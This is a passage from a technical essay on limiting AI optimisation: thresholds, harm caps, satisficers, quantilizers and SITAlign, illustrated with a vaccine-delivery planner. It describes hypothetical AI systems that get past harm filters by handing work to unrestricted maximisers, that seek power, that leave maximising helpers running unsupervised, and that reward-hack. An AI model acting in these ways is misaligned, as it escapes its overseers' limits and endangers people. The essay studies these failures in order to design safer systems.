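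If the robot's optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute that the goal leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could score higher by lowering one of them a little and using the freed resources to raise an attribute the goal includes.

That may not be a disaster if the minimum is tolerable. The main theorem therefore adds two conditions. The first is that changing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable (formally, the set of feasible states with utility at least *u* is compact for every *u*). The second is that at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Under these conditions, optimising the incomplete goal for long enough pushes the person's utility below any given level, whichever attributes the goal includes and whichever algorithm the robot uses.

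Their illustration is a website that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The system's goal includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these start at 1 each, while diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and no value can fall below 0. If the system raises both measured values equally and takes only what it needs from the other two, this happens:

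| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |

The system does good at first, then undoes it and keeps optimising. An agent with a threshold might stop before undoing the good. If the goal were a combined total of 10 for revenue and engagement, the system could stop at the third row, which happens to be the best state. The theorem doesn't apply to such an agent because it covers only optimisation pushed to its limit.

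But stopping at a threshold is safe here only because the system took no more than it needed. It could also reach 5 on both measured attributes while letting diversity and well-being fall to 0. It would then have met its target exactly, but the total would have dropped from 16 to 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. If we know only that the measured attributes are improving, the system might be improving them slightly while destroying a vast amount of something else. In that worst case, the best policy is to switch it off before it starts.

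They get a better result by assuming an *efficient* robot, which never changes an attribute more than its progress on the goal requires. They also assume that the goal mentions the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, meaning the increase in utility per unit of resources spent. In the website example, an attribute with value *s* has a sensitivity of 1/(2*s*). Revenue and engagement start at 0.5 and the other two attributes at 0.07, so the designer was right to put revenue and engagement in the goal. Under these assumptions, every gain on the goal within some region around the starting state also raises utility. In the table, these gains continue until all four attributes reach 5, where their sensitivities are equal.

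So a threshold can protect the things a measure omits if the agent is efficient and the threshold lies inside that region. But the vaccine planner still minimises steps. The theorem doesn't strictly cover steps, because they come in whole numbers, but the argument behind it still works. The planner will give up something unmeasured if that saves a step, as it did with the ambulance.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is to make the robot hold constant every attribute the goal doesn't mention, so that any gain on the goal is a gain overall. They accept that this is difficult when nobody knows what all the attributes are. Armstrong and Levinstein's impact measure is an attempt to do this. The second is for a person to revise the goal often, which works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't interfere with their ability to revise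 the goal.

### A moral definition of harm

Maybe the designers should give the planner a moral theory of harm instead of a list of harms. *Deontology* seems like the natural choice. In this family of moral theories, people have duties to do or avoid certain kinds of act, and these duties don't depend mainly on how good the consequences are. One familiar deontological rule bans causing harm, whatever the benefit, and it looks a lot like a harm cap.

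D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that an AI system that follows a standard version of deontology need not be safe. Many deontologists think that the reasons against harming are much stronger than the reasons in favour of benefiting. D'Alessandro shows how this innocent-looking principle can lead to the conclusion that nobody should have children:

1. Having a child causes a person to exist who will feel both pain and pleasure.
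2. Causing pain is a way of harming, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting.
3. A harmful act is wrong unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
4. For a typical life, the benefits aren't dramatically greater.
5. So having a child is wrong.

The argument doesn't need the claim that most lives are bad. A mostly good life is still not good enough for step 3.

A vaccine planner would have a similar problem if its harm measure counted everything that follows from the delivery. The 100 patients will live for decades, and at least one will almost certainly have a serious accident in that time, so every plan that saves them would exceed a cap of 0.01.

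An AI that reasoned like this might refuse to act. Deontological rules usually govern an agent's own actions, so they don't require it to kill people to stop them from having children. But D'Alessandro points out that the AI might also want to prevent its own future wrongs. If it expects people to use it to settle other galaxies and create 10<sup>23</sup> new beings, it might prefer to disable 10<sup>10</sup> people now. Some philosophers defend the premise that a person should violate a few rights today if that keeps them from violating more later. If the AI's rules forbid this too, its nearest unblocked strategy could be to persuade everyone to stop having children, since honest persuasion is acceptable on almost any view.

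D'Alessandro also considers adding strict safety rules to the moral theory, so that the AI follows the theory unless doing so would break a rule. Banning any risk of serious harm leaves the AI unable to do anything. If the rules ban only risks above some probability, the AI has no basis for choosing between two forbidden acts, even if one would kill a thousand people and the other would kill everyone. The filter also doesn't rank the plans it rejects, so the designer needs a separate procedure for when no plan passes.

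This argument undermines the hope that a principled definition of harm must be safe. A narrow definition misses the heart attack, and a broad one counts the patients' later lives as a reason not to save them. But the argument falls far short of showing that a vaccine planner would choose to end humanity. Many deontologists would reject step 3 or step 4, and a cap that counts deaths would rule out killing 10<sup>10</sup> people. D'Alessandro claims only that many ways of giving AI a moral theory carry such risks.

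### A plan with one step

Harm can also get past the filter when the planner hands the work to something that has no filter. Suppose the search finds a program that will organise any delivery and accepts no limits on how it does so. Call giving it the job plan E. (The boat in the discussion of slack briefly had this letter.)

| Plan | Expected doses | Success | Serious harm within a week | Steps |
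|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: van with backup | 97 | 0.97 | 0.004 | 5 |
| E: give the job to an unrestricted logistics program | 99 | 0.99 | 0.008 | 1 |

Plan E meets all three thresholds and ranks first, with four fewer steps than the next plan. Preferring simple plans doesn't prevent this, because handing over a job is among the simplest things a planner can do.

The estimates are accurate but cover only one week, and the program may run longer. Suppose it keeps running, with an independent 0.008 chance of causing serious harm each week. Plan B ends when the doses arrive.

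| Period evaluated | Harm from B | Harm from E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 2 weeks | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| 1 year | 0.004 | 0.34 |

Plan E would fail the cap of 0.01 if the planner looked just one week further ahead.

### Why a satisficer might build a maximiser

Armstrong's 2011 essay, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, makes a general argument that agents with thresholds will do this sort of thing. If E(*U*) is the expected value of a utility *U*, then

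E(*U*, given an agent that maximises *U*) ≥ E(*U*, given an agent that satisfices *U*)

because the maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, and the satisficer sometimes doesn't. (Armstrong makes an exception for worlds in which others punish an agent for being a maximiser.) So if a satisficer has some strategy that meets its threshold, turning itself into a maximiser and letting that maximiser carry out the strategy must also meet it. When the strategy is complicated and the transformation is simple, transforming is the easier way to reach the goal.

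The title overstates the result. The inequality shows that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to the satisficer, not that the satisficer prefers it. One reader asked why an agent whose expected utility was already high enough wouldn't stay as it was. Armstrong answered that staying the same might not meet the threshold, but becoming a maximiser would.

Another reader invented a game show in which a satisficer called Sally can meet her target only by turning herself into a maximiser. Her target is nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. She knows that as a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected total is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which misses the target. As a maximiser, she would hold out for ten, which raises her expected total to (8 + 10)/2 = 9 and meets the target. She therefore rewrites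 herself as a maximiser before the toss.

Sally runs into trouble because she applies her threshold again after the toss, as the van planner did in the village without a nurse. If she could commit to a complete policy at the start, she would plan to refuse the nine. Armstrong concluded that such an agent would still behave like a maximiser. But that holds only when the target can't be met without maximising, as in this game. A reader pointed out that when several policies meet the target, the agent can use its original tie-breaker to choose among them.

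The argument also has a gap when there is a harm cap. A program that maximises doses scores at least as well on doses as any other, but nothing in the inequality makes it score well on harm. A reader of Armstrong's essay raised a similar point about agents with several goals, since maximising one can ruin another. Armstrong replied that an agent with thresholds *N*<sub>1</sub> and *N*<sub>2</sub> on the expected values of *U*<sub>1</sub> and *U*<sub>2</sub> could combine them into

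*U*<sub>3</sub> = min(*U*<sub>1</sub> − *N*<sub>1</sub>, *U*<sub>2</sub> − *N*<sub>2</sub>)

and require an expected *U*<sub>3</sub> above 0. This isn't quite equivalent. Plan B meets the success threshold and the harm cap separately, but each failed delivery counts as −0.95 and each good one as at most 0.01, so its expected *U*<sub>3</sub> is below 0. In any case, a maximiser of *U*<sub>3</sub> would be trying to avoid harm as well as deliver doses. Plan E gets past the vaccine planner's filter because the harm measure stops after a week, not because of Armstrong's inequality.

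A satisficer could also build a maximiser instead of rewriting itself. One reply to Armstrong said the real problem was a satisficer that builds a maximising assistant to gather resources, is then satisfied, and leaves the assistant running unsupervised. In another online exchange, a participant imagined someone asking an AI for a cheeseburger with a probability of at least 90%. The usual burger place is closed, so the AI tries its next simplest plan, which is to get a few more computers to do extra planning. It instructs them to maximise the probability of a cheeseburger, because an instruction to stop at 90% would be slightly longer and give the AI no advantage.

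This problem is serious for a planner that ranks by simplicity, because every limit on a delegate takes extra words or steps to impose. "Deliver the doses" is shorter than "deliver the doses, stop at a 0.95 chance of success and hurt nobody", so the planner drops any limit that its thresholds don't require.

Arbital's *Mild optimization* calls a way of thinking *reflectively consistent* if an agent that uses it would approve of it, and *reflectively stable* if the agent would also reject the alternatives. Satisficing is consistent but not stable, because a satisficer would accept a plan to build another satisficer and may equally accept a plan to build a maximiser. The filter also lacks stability, and the problem is worse if the maximiser takes fewer steps to build, because the planner then prefers it.

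The article adds that the change can be smaller than building a new agent. Ordinary reasoning has many points where taking the best option is as easy as taking a good enough one. Even a thermostat pushes the world somewhat toward a certain state, so it is hard to separate tools from delegates.

### Counting what the delegate does later

The most direct reply is to count the program's later effects as part of plan E. In the example, evaluating two weeks instead of one is enough. In general, the planner has to evaluate a period long enough to cover everything the delegate might do, and it needs a world model that can predict it. If the delegate is better at planning than the planner, it will probably find options that the planner didn't foresee. In that case, the reply depends heavily on the assumption that every estimate is accurate.

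A longer period also brings back the problem with broad definitions of harm, because it includes the patients' later accidents. The planner would then have to measure harm against a baseline, which somebody has to choose. Alternatively, the designer could require any delegate to shut down when the doses arrive, so that a week is long enough. This works if the delegate can't prevent or get around the shutdown.

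### Making delegates obey the same thresholds

*Mild optimization* suggests that a mild AI could build another AI as long as the new one is equally mild. It also suggests counting the new AI's optimising power as the builder's own, and rejecting plans that use too much in total. The vaccine planner could then use a logistics program that had the same thresholds, and that program could use another only if it had them too.

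For this, the planner must be able to recognise a delegate. If any person or program that does part of the work counts, the driver in plan B counts too, and nobody has shown that she accepts a 0.95 chance of success as good enough. If only AI systems count, the planner can hire a company that uses one. Armstrong agreed with a reader that it is very tricky to program an agent not to unleash a maximiser or anything like one.

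The planner must also be able to check what rule a delegate actually follows. If it uses several delegates, they must share one risk budget. Sharing thresholds also doesn't help with harms that the planner's measure omits, because a delegate that inherits that measure will take the ambulance too.

### Setting a maximum as well as a minimum

A third idea is to give the agent no utility for overshooting its target. A reader of Armstrong's essay proposed an agent with a utility of 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. Building an ordinary paperclip maximiser would push that number far past 11, so the agent has a positive reason not to build one, rather than just being indifferent. The agent only has to predict the number of paperclips and doesn't need to recognise what a maximiser is.

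However, the maximum has to apply to something that a dangerous delegate would overshoot. A maximum of 100 expected doses does not exclude plan E, which delivers 99. A maximum of 0.985 on the probability of success would exclude it, but also a very reliable van. Limits on the number of vehicles, the amount of money or the computing power under the delegate's control seem more promising, because an unrestricted program is likely to acquire more of them than a delivery needs. But the designer has to know which resources matter, and the list of resources can have gaps just like the list of harms.

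An agent given a target range could also build a program that maximises the probability of ending up with between 8 and 11 paperclips. That program would have reason to count its paperclips forever, because each recount could slightly raise that probability.

### Do agents with thresholds tend to seek power?

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a theorem that covers satisficers as well as maximisers. The paper's simplest example is a position in Pac-Man where a ghost kills him if he goes left, but he can end up with a cherry or an apple if he goes right. Going right counts as seeking power in the paper's sense because it keeps more outcomes open.

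The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways, and in four of them a fruit has the highest value. A maximiser must survive to get either fruit, so it survives under most assignments, even though nobody made survival a goal.

A decision rule is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes, *A*, to another, *B*, if changing its goal can switch its choice from *A* to *B*. If rearranging the values turns each assignment that makes the rule favour *A* into *n* assignments that make it favour *B*, with no overlaps between them, then at least *n* times as many assignments favour *B* as favour *A*. In Pac-Man, *n* is 2. The theorem applies even to rules that choose badly, such as minimising utility, and to any rule that depends only on the expected utility of the options.

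Turner and Tadepalli define a satisficer as an agent that chooses with equal probability among the options that meet its threshold. With a threshold of 3, outcomes worth 10 or 5 pass. The last column shows a planner that applies the same filter and then takes the quickest passing outcome. That outcome is death because the ghost is nearby.

| Value of death | Number of assignments | Maximiser | Random satisficer | Filter, then quickest |
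|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | dies | dies half the time | dies |
| 5 | 2 | survives | dies half the time | dies |
| 0 | 2 | survives | survives | survives |
| Average chance of survival | | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Over the six assignments, the satisficer survives exactly as often as the maximiser. If survival is a form of power-seeking, the threshold does not reduce it here. This result counts against the view that an agent will seek less power merely because it optimises less.

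The theorem does not cover the last column because the planner there considers speed as well as utility, and that planner shows the opposite tendency. *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, a post about the paper, likewise limits the claim to satisficers as its author formalised them. A planner that ranks passing plans by how little they disrupt could avoid the tendency to keep options open. One that ranks them by number of steps could choose plan E far more often than random selection would.

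The theorem is also limited because it counts possible goals, and designers don't choose goals by shuffling values at random. It doesn't address a harm cap, and keeping options open in a maze is different from taking power from people. Turner and Tadepalli say they haven't proved that anyone will build AI that seeks power over the world, and they exclude systems that share human interests or aren't retargetable. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how much such theorems bear on the risk of a catastrophe for humanity and, judging by the title, he is skeptical.

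## Choosing at random among the passing plans

Once the ambulance plan passes the filter, a planner that ranks by number of steps always chooses it, while one that picks at random among the passing plans chooses it only when it happens to be drawn.

In an online debate about whether advanced AI would lead to ruin, one participant proposed a planner that generates candidate plans for a fixed number of cycles, then picks one at random from those whose estimated utility is above a threshold. If there are none, it does nothing. The designers might forget to penalise some route to disaster, such as cornering the world's grain market, and a maximiser would take that route if it scored best. But the participant saw no special reason why most candidate plans would involve it.

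Someone objected that satisficers tend to seek power too. The participant replied that what matters is how much more common the dangerous plans are. If they outnumber the safe ones by ten to one, a check that catches 90% of them brings the odds back to even. Nobody knows the real ratio, as the participant admitted, and it depends heavily on how the planner generates its candidates. Suppose three planners each draw from 1,000 passing plans for the vaccine delivery:

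| How the planner generates candidates | Passing plans that take an emergency vehicle | Chance of picking one |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the clinic's dispatchers | 1 | 0.1% |
| List short plans | 200 | 20% |
| Make small changes to the fastest plan so far | 900 | 90% |

The filter and the random draw are the same in every row.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives a guarantee for an agent that chooses similarly. Some states are corrupt, meaning the agent observes the wrong reward there. The agent picks uniformly among the *N* states with an observed reward of at least *δ*. If *m* of those are corrupt and truly worth nothing, its average true reward is at least (1 − *m*/*N*)*δ*. With 1,000 states above a threshold of 0.9 and 20 of them corrupt, the guarantee is 0.88. If raising the threshold to 0.99 leaves only 25 states, including the same 20, the guarantee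 drops to about 0.2.

### Quantilizers

In a uniform draw, fifty slightly different versions of a van route are together fifty times as likely to be chosen as a single distinct plan. To avoid this, the designer can choose a *base distribution*, a reference probability distribution over plans. It might give each plan the probability that a trusted dispatcher would choose it.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, used a base distribution to define the *quantilizer*. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer sorts actions by expected utility and draws one at random from the top fraction of the distribution. That fraction is called *q*, and it refers to a share of the probability, not of the number of plans. Here is a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1, using expected doses as the utility:

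| Plan | Expected doses | Base probability | Quantilizer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the highway | 99.99 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| D: two vans with checks | 98 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| B: van with backup | 97 | 0.169999 | 0.69999 |
| A: one van | 92 | 0.8 | 0 |

The quantilizer goes down the list until it has a tenth of the base probability. The highway closure and D fit within that tenth, and B takes up the rest. The quantilizer then divides these probabilities by 0.1 so that they add up to one. A maximiser would close the highway every time, while the quantilizer does so once in 100,000 deliveries. With *q* = 1 it would imitate the dispatcher, and as *q* approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser over the plans the dispatcher might choose.

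The planner can choose at random among the passing plans without listing every possible plan. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe an approximation for language models that draws many responses and returns a random one from the top fraction. To approximate *q* = 0.01, the vaccine planner could draw 10,000 plans from the base distribution and randomly pick one of the best 100.

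### Why the guarantee covers harms nobody measured

Let γ(*p*) be the base probability of plan *p*, and let *Q*(*p*) be the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. Let *c*(*p*) be any cost that is never negative. Then

*Q*(*p*) ≤ γ(*p*)/*q* for every plan *p*

Σ *Q*(*p*)*c*(*p*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ γ(*p*)*c*(*p*)

The first line holds because the quantilizer either drops a plan or keeps some or all of its base probability and divides that by *q*. Multiplying by *c*(*p*) and summing over all plans gives the second line, so the expected cost is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution.

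Suppose a plan drawn from the base distribution has a one in a million chance of killing someone. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer's chance is at most 100 times as high, or one in 10,000. The proof works even if nobody knows what *c* is. If the dispatcher would almost never take the ambulance, the quantilizer rarely takes it either, even though the harm measure leaves out the heart attack. The guarantee also holds when the utility estimates are wrong, since the proof doesn't depend on them.

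A quantilizer has the highest expected utility of any selection rule that keeps every non-negative expected cost within 1/*q* times its base level. If a rule gave some plan *p* a probability above γ(*p*)/*q*, a cost of 1 for that plan and 0 for all others would break the limit. Each plan therefore has a maximum probability, and the planner maximises expected utility by giving the highest-scoring plans their maximum first, as a quantilizer does.

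If the base distribution contains a million equally probable plans, a planner that always returns the same one multiplies that plan's probability by a million. The planner has to randomise to avoid this. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, notes that the same problem affects even a planner that picks the plan with the best weighted sum of utility and similarity to human behaviour. Its worst-case loss grows without limit as the number of possible actions increases.

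### Drawing from the plans that pass

The same proof works for a filter. Let *r* be the share of the base distribution that passes the filter. If the planner draws plans from the base distribution until one passes, it chooses each passing plan with probability γ(*p*)/*r*. Its expected cost is therefore at most 1/*r* times the expected cost of a single draw from the base distribution. The version with several thresholds and a final ranking is a short derivation for the vaccine planner, not a theorem from the literature.

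Choosing at random gives up any preference for simplicity. To recover some of it, the planner can draw *k* passing plans at random and return the simplest. It can return a plan *p* only if *p* comes up in at least one of the *k* draws, and by Boole's inequality the probability of that is at most *k*γ(*p*)/*r*. The expected harm is therefore at most *k*/*r* times the base level. If 5% of the base distribution passes and *k* is ten, the factor is 10/0.05 = 200, so a base harm of one in a million becomes at most 2 in 10,000.

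Taking the simplest of *all* passing plans has no such limit. If the dispatcher would choose the simplest one once in a billion deliveries, the planner raises its probability from one in a billion to 1.

Research on *best-of-N*, a common method for language models, shows the effect of increasing *k*. The method draws *N* responses and returns the one with the highest estimated reward. Sriraman and Block use the fact that this raises the probability of any response by a factor of at most *N*. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that a large *N* leads to reward hacking, where the method picks responses that look good only because the reward estimate is wrong. Drawing from a fixed top fraction limits the increase in any response's probability to a factor of 1/*q*, however many samples are drawn.

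The *k*/*r* limit is a worst case, in which the filter removes none of the harmful plans. A good filter would do much better. But the limit holds only if the planner draws from the base distribution and then filters. This can be slow, so a designer might prefer to train a model to produce passing plans directly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites examples in which no model that writes text piece by piece can match the filtered distribution, even though the check is simple. The closest such model may differ greatly from that distribution, so the limit isn't guaranteed to hold for a planner trained this way.

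### Finding a safe base distribution

Multiplying a harm by 200 is acceptable only if the harm was tiny to begin with. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely to be fine, even if nobody has checked the apples. The paper also raises the questions of where a trusted distribution would come from and how to estimate its expected error.

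Some obvious ways to weight the random choice are bad. Turner and Tadepalli's results on retargetable rules cover quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, so treating all options equally offers no obvious protection against power-seeking. Weighting plans by length is closely related to a thought experiment by Bensinger, who expected a random successful plan to kill everyone.

A quantilizer has little advantage over a maximiser limited to short plans if its base distribution depends only on plan length. Suppose a plan of *n* bits has a base probability of 2<sup>−*n*</sup>. A quantilizer with *q* = 2<sup>−*n*</sup> then performs about as well as a maximiser that can only use plans of up to about *n* bits. The two also have similar guarantees, because that maximiser raises no plan's probability by more than a factor of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. One critic dismissed quantilizers altogether on these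 grounds, but this seems to me a reason to use a different distribution.

Human behaviour is the natural alternative, but the planner will usually have only a learned imitation of it. Suppose the dispatcher would choose a deadly plan once in a million times, but the imitation was trained on too little data to rule that plan out and would choose it once in 1,000 times. With *q* = 0.01, the limit on the probability that the planner will choose that plan rises from one in 10,000 to one in ten.

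*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) analyses this problem for a related method, which penalises an agent for departing from a base policy that imitates a trusted person. An optimiser can exploit strange possibilities that the imitation isn't confident enough to exclude. The paper proposes a pessimistic imitation that gives an action little probability if the trusted person might never take it, and asks for help when it is unsure. However, there may be no policy close to such an imitation, and people may have to keep helping.

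If the designer has several possible base distributions and doesn't know which are safe, the planner can look for plans on which they agree. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose an algorithm for this. Suppose the planner has imitations of three dispatchers and at least two are safe:

1. Pick one of the three at random and draw a plan from it.
2. Find the probability that each of the three gives to that plan.
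3. Accept the plan with a probability equal to the average of the two lowest figures divided by the average of all three.
4. If the planner rejects the plan, try again, up to *R* times. Then return no plan.

For a van route with probabilities of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12, the chance of acceptance is 0.09/0.10, or 90%. If one imitation gives a sabotage plan a probability of 0.3 and the others give it one in a million, the chance of acceptance is about one in 100,000. The risk of any kind of harm is at most *R* times the average risk of the two safest imitations, and again nobody has to define the harm. However, the planner often returns nothing if the safe imitations rarely agree, and Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little in their outputs.

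A human base distribution could also help with delegation. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under the base distribution. That works for plan E, the unrestricted logistics program, if the dispatcher would almost never use such a program. But people often write and run software, and *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to build successors that also quantilize. The guarantee ensures only that it builds a dangerous successor at most 1/*q* times as often as the base distribution does.

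### Hard tasks and repeated choices

The harder the task, the fewer of the dispatcher's plans pass. With a base harm of one in a million, the limits are:

| Share of the base distribution that passes | Limit for one random passing plan | Limit for the simplest of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 in a million | 20 in a million |
| 0.05 | 20 in a million | 200 in a million |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.000001 | none | none |

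The planner would also need about a million draws to find each passing plan in the last row. A cleverer search would be faster, but it would no longer draw from the base distribution. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 keeps its limit of 100 however hard the task is, but on a hard task it may return a plan that doesn't work. The vaccine planner could combine the two approaches by refusing to act if fewer than one draw in 100 passes.

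Designers may be tempted to loosen such limits. *Embedded Agency* describes the level of risk as a knob that seems to improve performance as the designer turns it, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. Keeping the limits tight also has a drawback. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting the amount of optimisation restricts an agent's planning everywhere, and doesn't expect the method's benefits to justify its drawbacks.

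Over 100 deliveries, a risk limit of 2 in 10,000 per delivery adds up to 2%, but some harms come only from a combination of choices. Suppose patients die only if the planner borrows the hospital's diesel three days running, and the dispatcher has a 0.1 probability of borrowing it on any given day. The base probability of borrowing it on all three days is 0.1<sup>3</sup> = 0.001. If plans that borrow diesel make up the top tenth, a quantilizer that chooses a new plan each day with *q* = 0.1 borrows it every day, and the patients die. Choosing a single plan for all three days with *q* = 0.1 would keep the probability of their deaths to at most 0.01.

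A more extreme example, from an online discussion of quantilizers, is a trading program that buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer happens to record the trades as ones and zeros, and after a million trades it runs the record as software. Each trade has a base probability of one half, so none looks unusual, yet together they could encode a dangerous AI. Quantilizing the whole sequence at once would guard against this, but the planner would have to choose all its actions, or at least a complete policy, in advance.

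### When quantilizing beats imitating or maximising

The proof assumes that a plan's hidden harm is never negative, but real plans can also have hidden benefits. Suppose half the dispatcher's plans have side effects that save ten lives, and the other half have side effects that kill ten people. The average effect is zero, but if the top 1% of plans all come from the harmful half, a quantilizer choosing among them kills ten people every time.

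Carey works out which approach has the best guarantee under different assumptions. A plan's true value is the utility the planner ranks by plus a hidden part, which averages at least −*L* over the human demonstrations.

| Hidden part of a plan's value | Best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Has a maximum but could be arbitrarily bad | Quantilizing |
| Has a minimum but could be arbitrarily good | Imitating or maximising |
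| Could be arbitrarily good or bad | Imitating |

In the first case, if the hidden part is never positive, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected utility minus *L*/*q*. The dispatcher in the earlier table delivers about 93 doses on average, and the quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 delivers about 97.3. If hidden losses are also counted in doses, imitating the dispatcher guarantees 93 − *L* and quantilizing guarantees 97.3 − 10*L*. So quantilizing has the better guarantee only if *L*, the average hidden loss of the dispatcher's plans, is less than about 0.47 doses.

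Carey also tested the idea on three simulated tasks, training quantilizers on the best-scoring human demonstrations. In the first, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the planner's score measured how far it leaned. In the second, a car had to climb a hill, but the score measured how far right it was. The third was a pinball game where the player could score points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want.

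In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better by the designer's true standard than agents trained to maximise the score. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did substantially better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at driving and pinball. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball, and Carey notes that the trained networks can fall short of it because they only approximate a quantilizer.

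## Tests of threshold methods in language models

Carey's quantilizers controlled a hopping robot, a car and a pinball game. Researchers have also tried thresholds on language models, usually to limit how harmful a model's answers are while making them as helpful as possible. Some methods build the threshold into the algorithm that trains the model or generates its text. Others state the threshold in the model's instructions and rely on the model to apply it.

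### How SITAlign applies a threshold

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability and then draws one. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), by Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues, presents SITAlign, a method that adjusts these probabilities as the model writes, without retraining the model. SITAlign maximises one quality of the answer, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above thresholds. Simon's work on satisficing inspired the method.

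*Reward models*, which are neural networks trained to predict how people would rate an answer, do the scoring. For each candidate token *z*, let *Q*<sub>1</sub>(*z*) be the average helpfulness score of the finished answer if *z* comes next, and let *Q*<sub>2</sub>(*z*) be the same for harmlessness. With a single threshold *τ*, SITAlign looks for probabilities *π*(*z*) that solve

maximise Σ *π*(*z*)*Q*<sub>1</sub>(*z*) − *β* × KL(*π*, *π*<sub>ref</sub>)

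subject to Σ *π*(*z*)*Q*<sub>2</sub>(*z*) ≥ *τ*

KL measures how far the new probabilities are from those of a reference model, *π*<sub>ref</sub>, and *β* sets how much that distance matters. The solution has the form

*π*(*z*) ∝ *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*z*) × exp((*Q*<sub>1</sub>(*z*) + *λQ*<sub>2</sub>(*z*))/*β*)

*λ* is a *Lagrange multiplier* that serves as the weight on harmlessness. If the answer would meet the threshold anyway, *λ* is zero. Otherwise *λ* is just large enough to bring the average up to the threshold. So SITAlign uses a weighted sum, but it calculates a new weight for every token, and the designer only has to choose the threshold. SITAlign avoids the problem with plans X, Y and Z, where no weight selected the compromise, because it can randomise.

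Suppose a dispatcher asks a language model how to get the vaccine to the clinic quickly, and the reference model is equally likely to start its answer with "Speed" or "Send". "Speed" tends to lead to reckless advice, with a helpfulness of 2 and a harmlessness of −20. "Send" tends to lead to the van with backup, with a helpfulness of 1 and a harmlessness of −4. The threshold on harmlessness is −12, and *β* is 1.

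| Multiplier *λ* | Chance of "Speed" | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | −15.7 |
| 0.0625 | 50% | −12 |
| 0.2 | 10% | −5.6 |

The correct multiplier is 0.0625, because it meets the threshold with the least loss of everything else. The model still starts with "Speed" half the time, because SITAlign's threshold applies to an average over what the model might write next. The harm cap in the van example similarly allowed a coin toss between the fast route and the slow one. A filter that scored finished answers and discarded any below −12 would reject the reckless advice every time.

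SITAlign then applies the threshold again at the next token, so it may be able to rescue an answer that began badly ("Speed limits still apply"). At each token, it does the following:

1. Draw ten candidate tokens from the baseline model.
2. Estimate each candidate's scores by letting a baseline model finish the answer and giving the result to the reward models.
3. Calculate the multipliers with an approximate formula, since an exact search would take too long.
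4. Draw the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

If the formula makes a multiplier too small, even the average misses the threshold. The algorithm also has no equivalent of "no plan", so when every candidate leads to too much harm, it still draws one of them.

### A small shortfall can still break the threshold

Chehade and colleagues prove limits on how far SITAlign falls short of the ideal solution. They measure the shortfall with the *Lagrangian*, which puts the objective and the threshold into one score:

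*L* = helpfulness − *β* × KL + *λ*(harmlessness − *τ*)

The first limit assumes that SITAlign uses the correct multipliers. It is tighter when the ideal answers are distributed much like the reference model's answers. The second limit covers the loss from approximating the multipliers, and it grows with *β*, the largest threshold and the multipliers' largest possible size. The proof replaces the actual error in the multipliers with that largest possible size, so a better approximation wouldn't tighten this limit.

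Neither limit shows that the answers meet the threshold, even on average. In the dispatcher's example, where the correct multiplier is 0.0625, missing the harmlessness threshold by 16 points lowers *L* by one point, the same as losing one point of helpfulness. An algorithm can therefore have a small shortfall even when its answers fall far below the threshold.

### SITAlign's results

Chehade and colleagues looked for a sensible threshold by generating answers to test prompts, scoring them with a harmlessness reward model and asking GPT-4 which were harmless. The scores ran from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers scoring −12 or more to be harmless, which suggested −12 as a threshold. Up to a tenth of the answers that meet this threshold may still be harmful by GPT-4's judgment.

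They then tested SITAlign in three settings:

| Data | Language model | Maximised | Held above a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Zephyr-7B-β | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
| Anthropic-HH | MPT-7B-Chat | Helpfulness | Humour |
| Summarize-from-Feedback | Minotaur-7B | Summary quality | Faithfulness |

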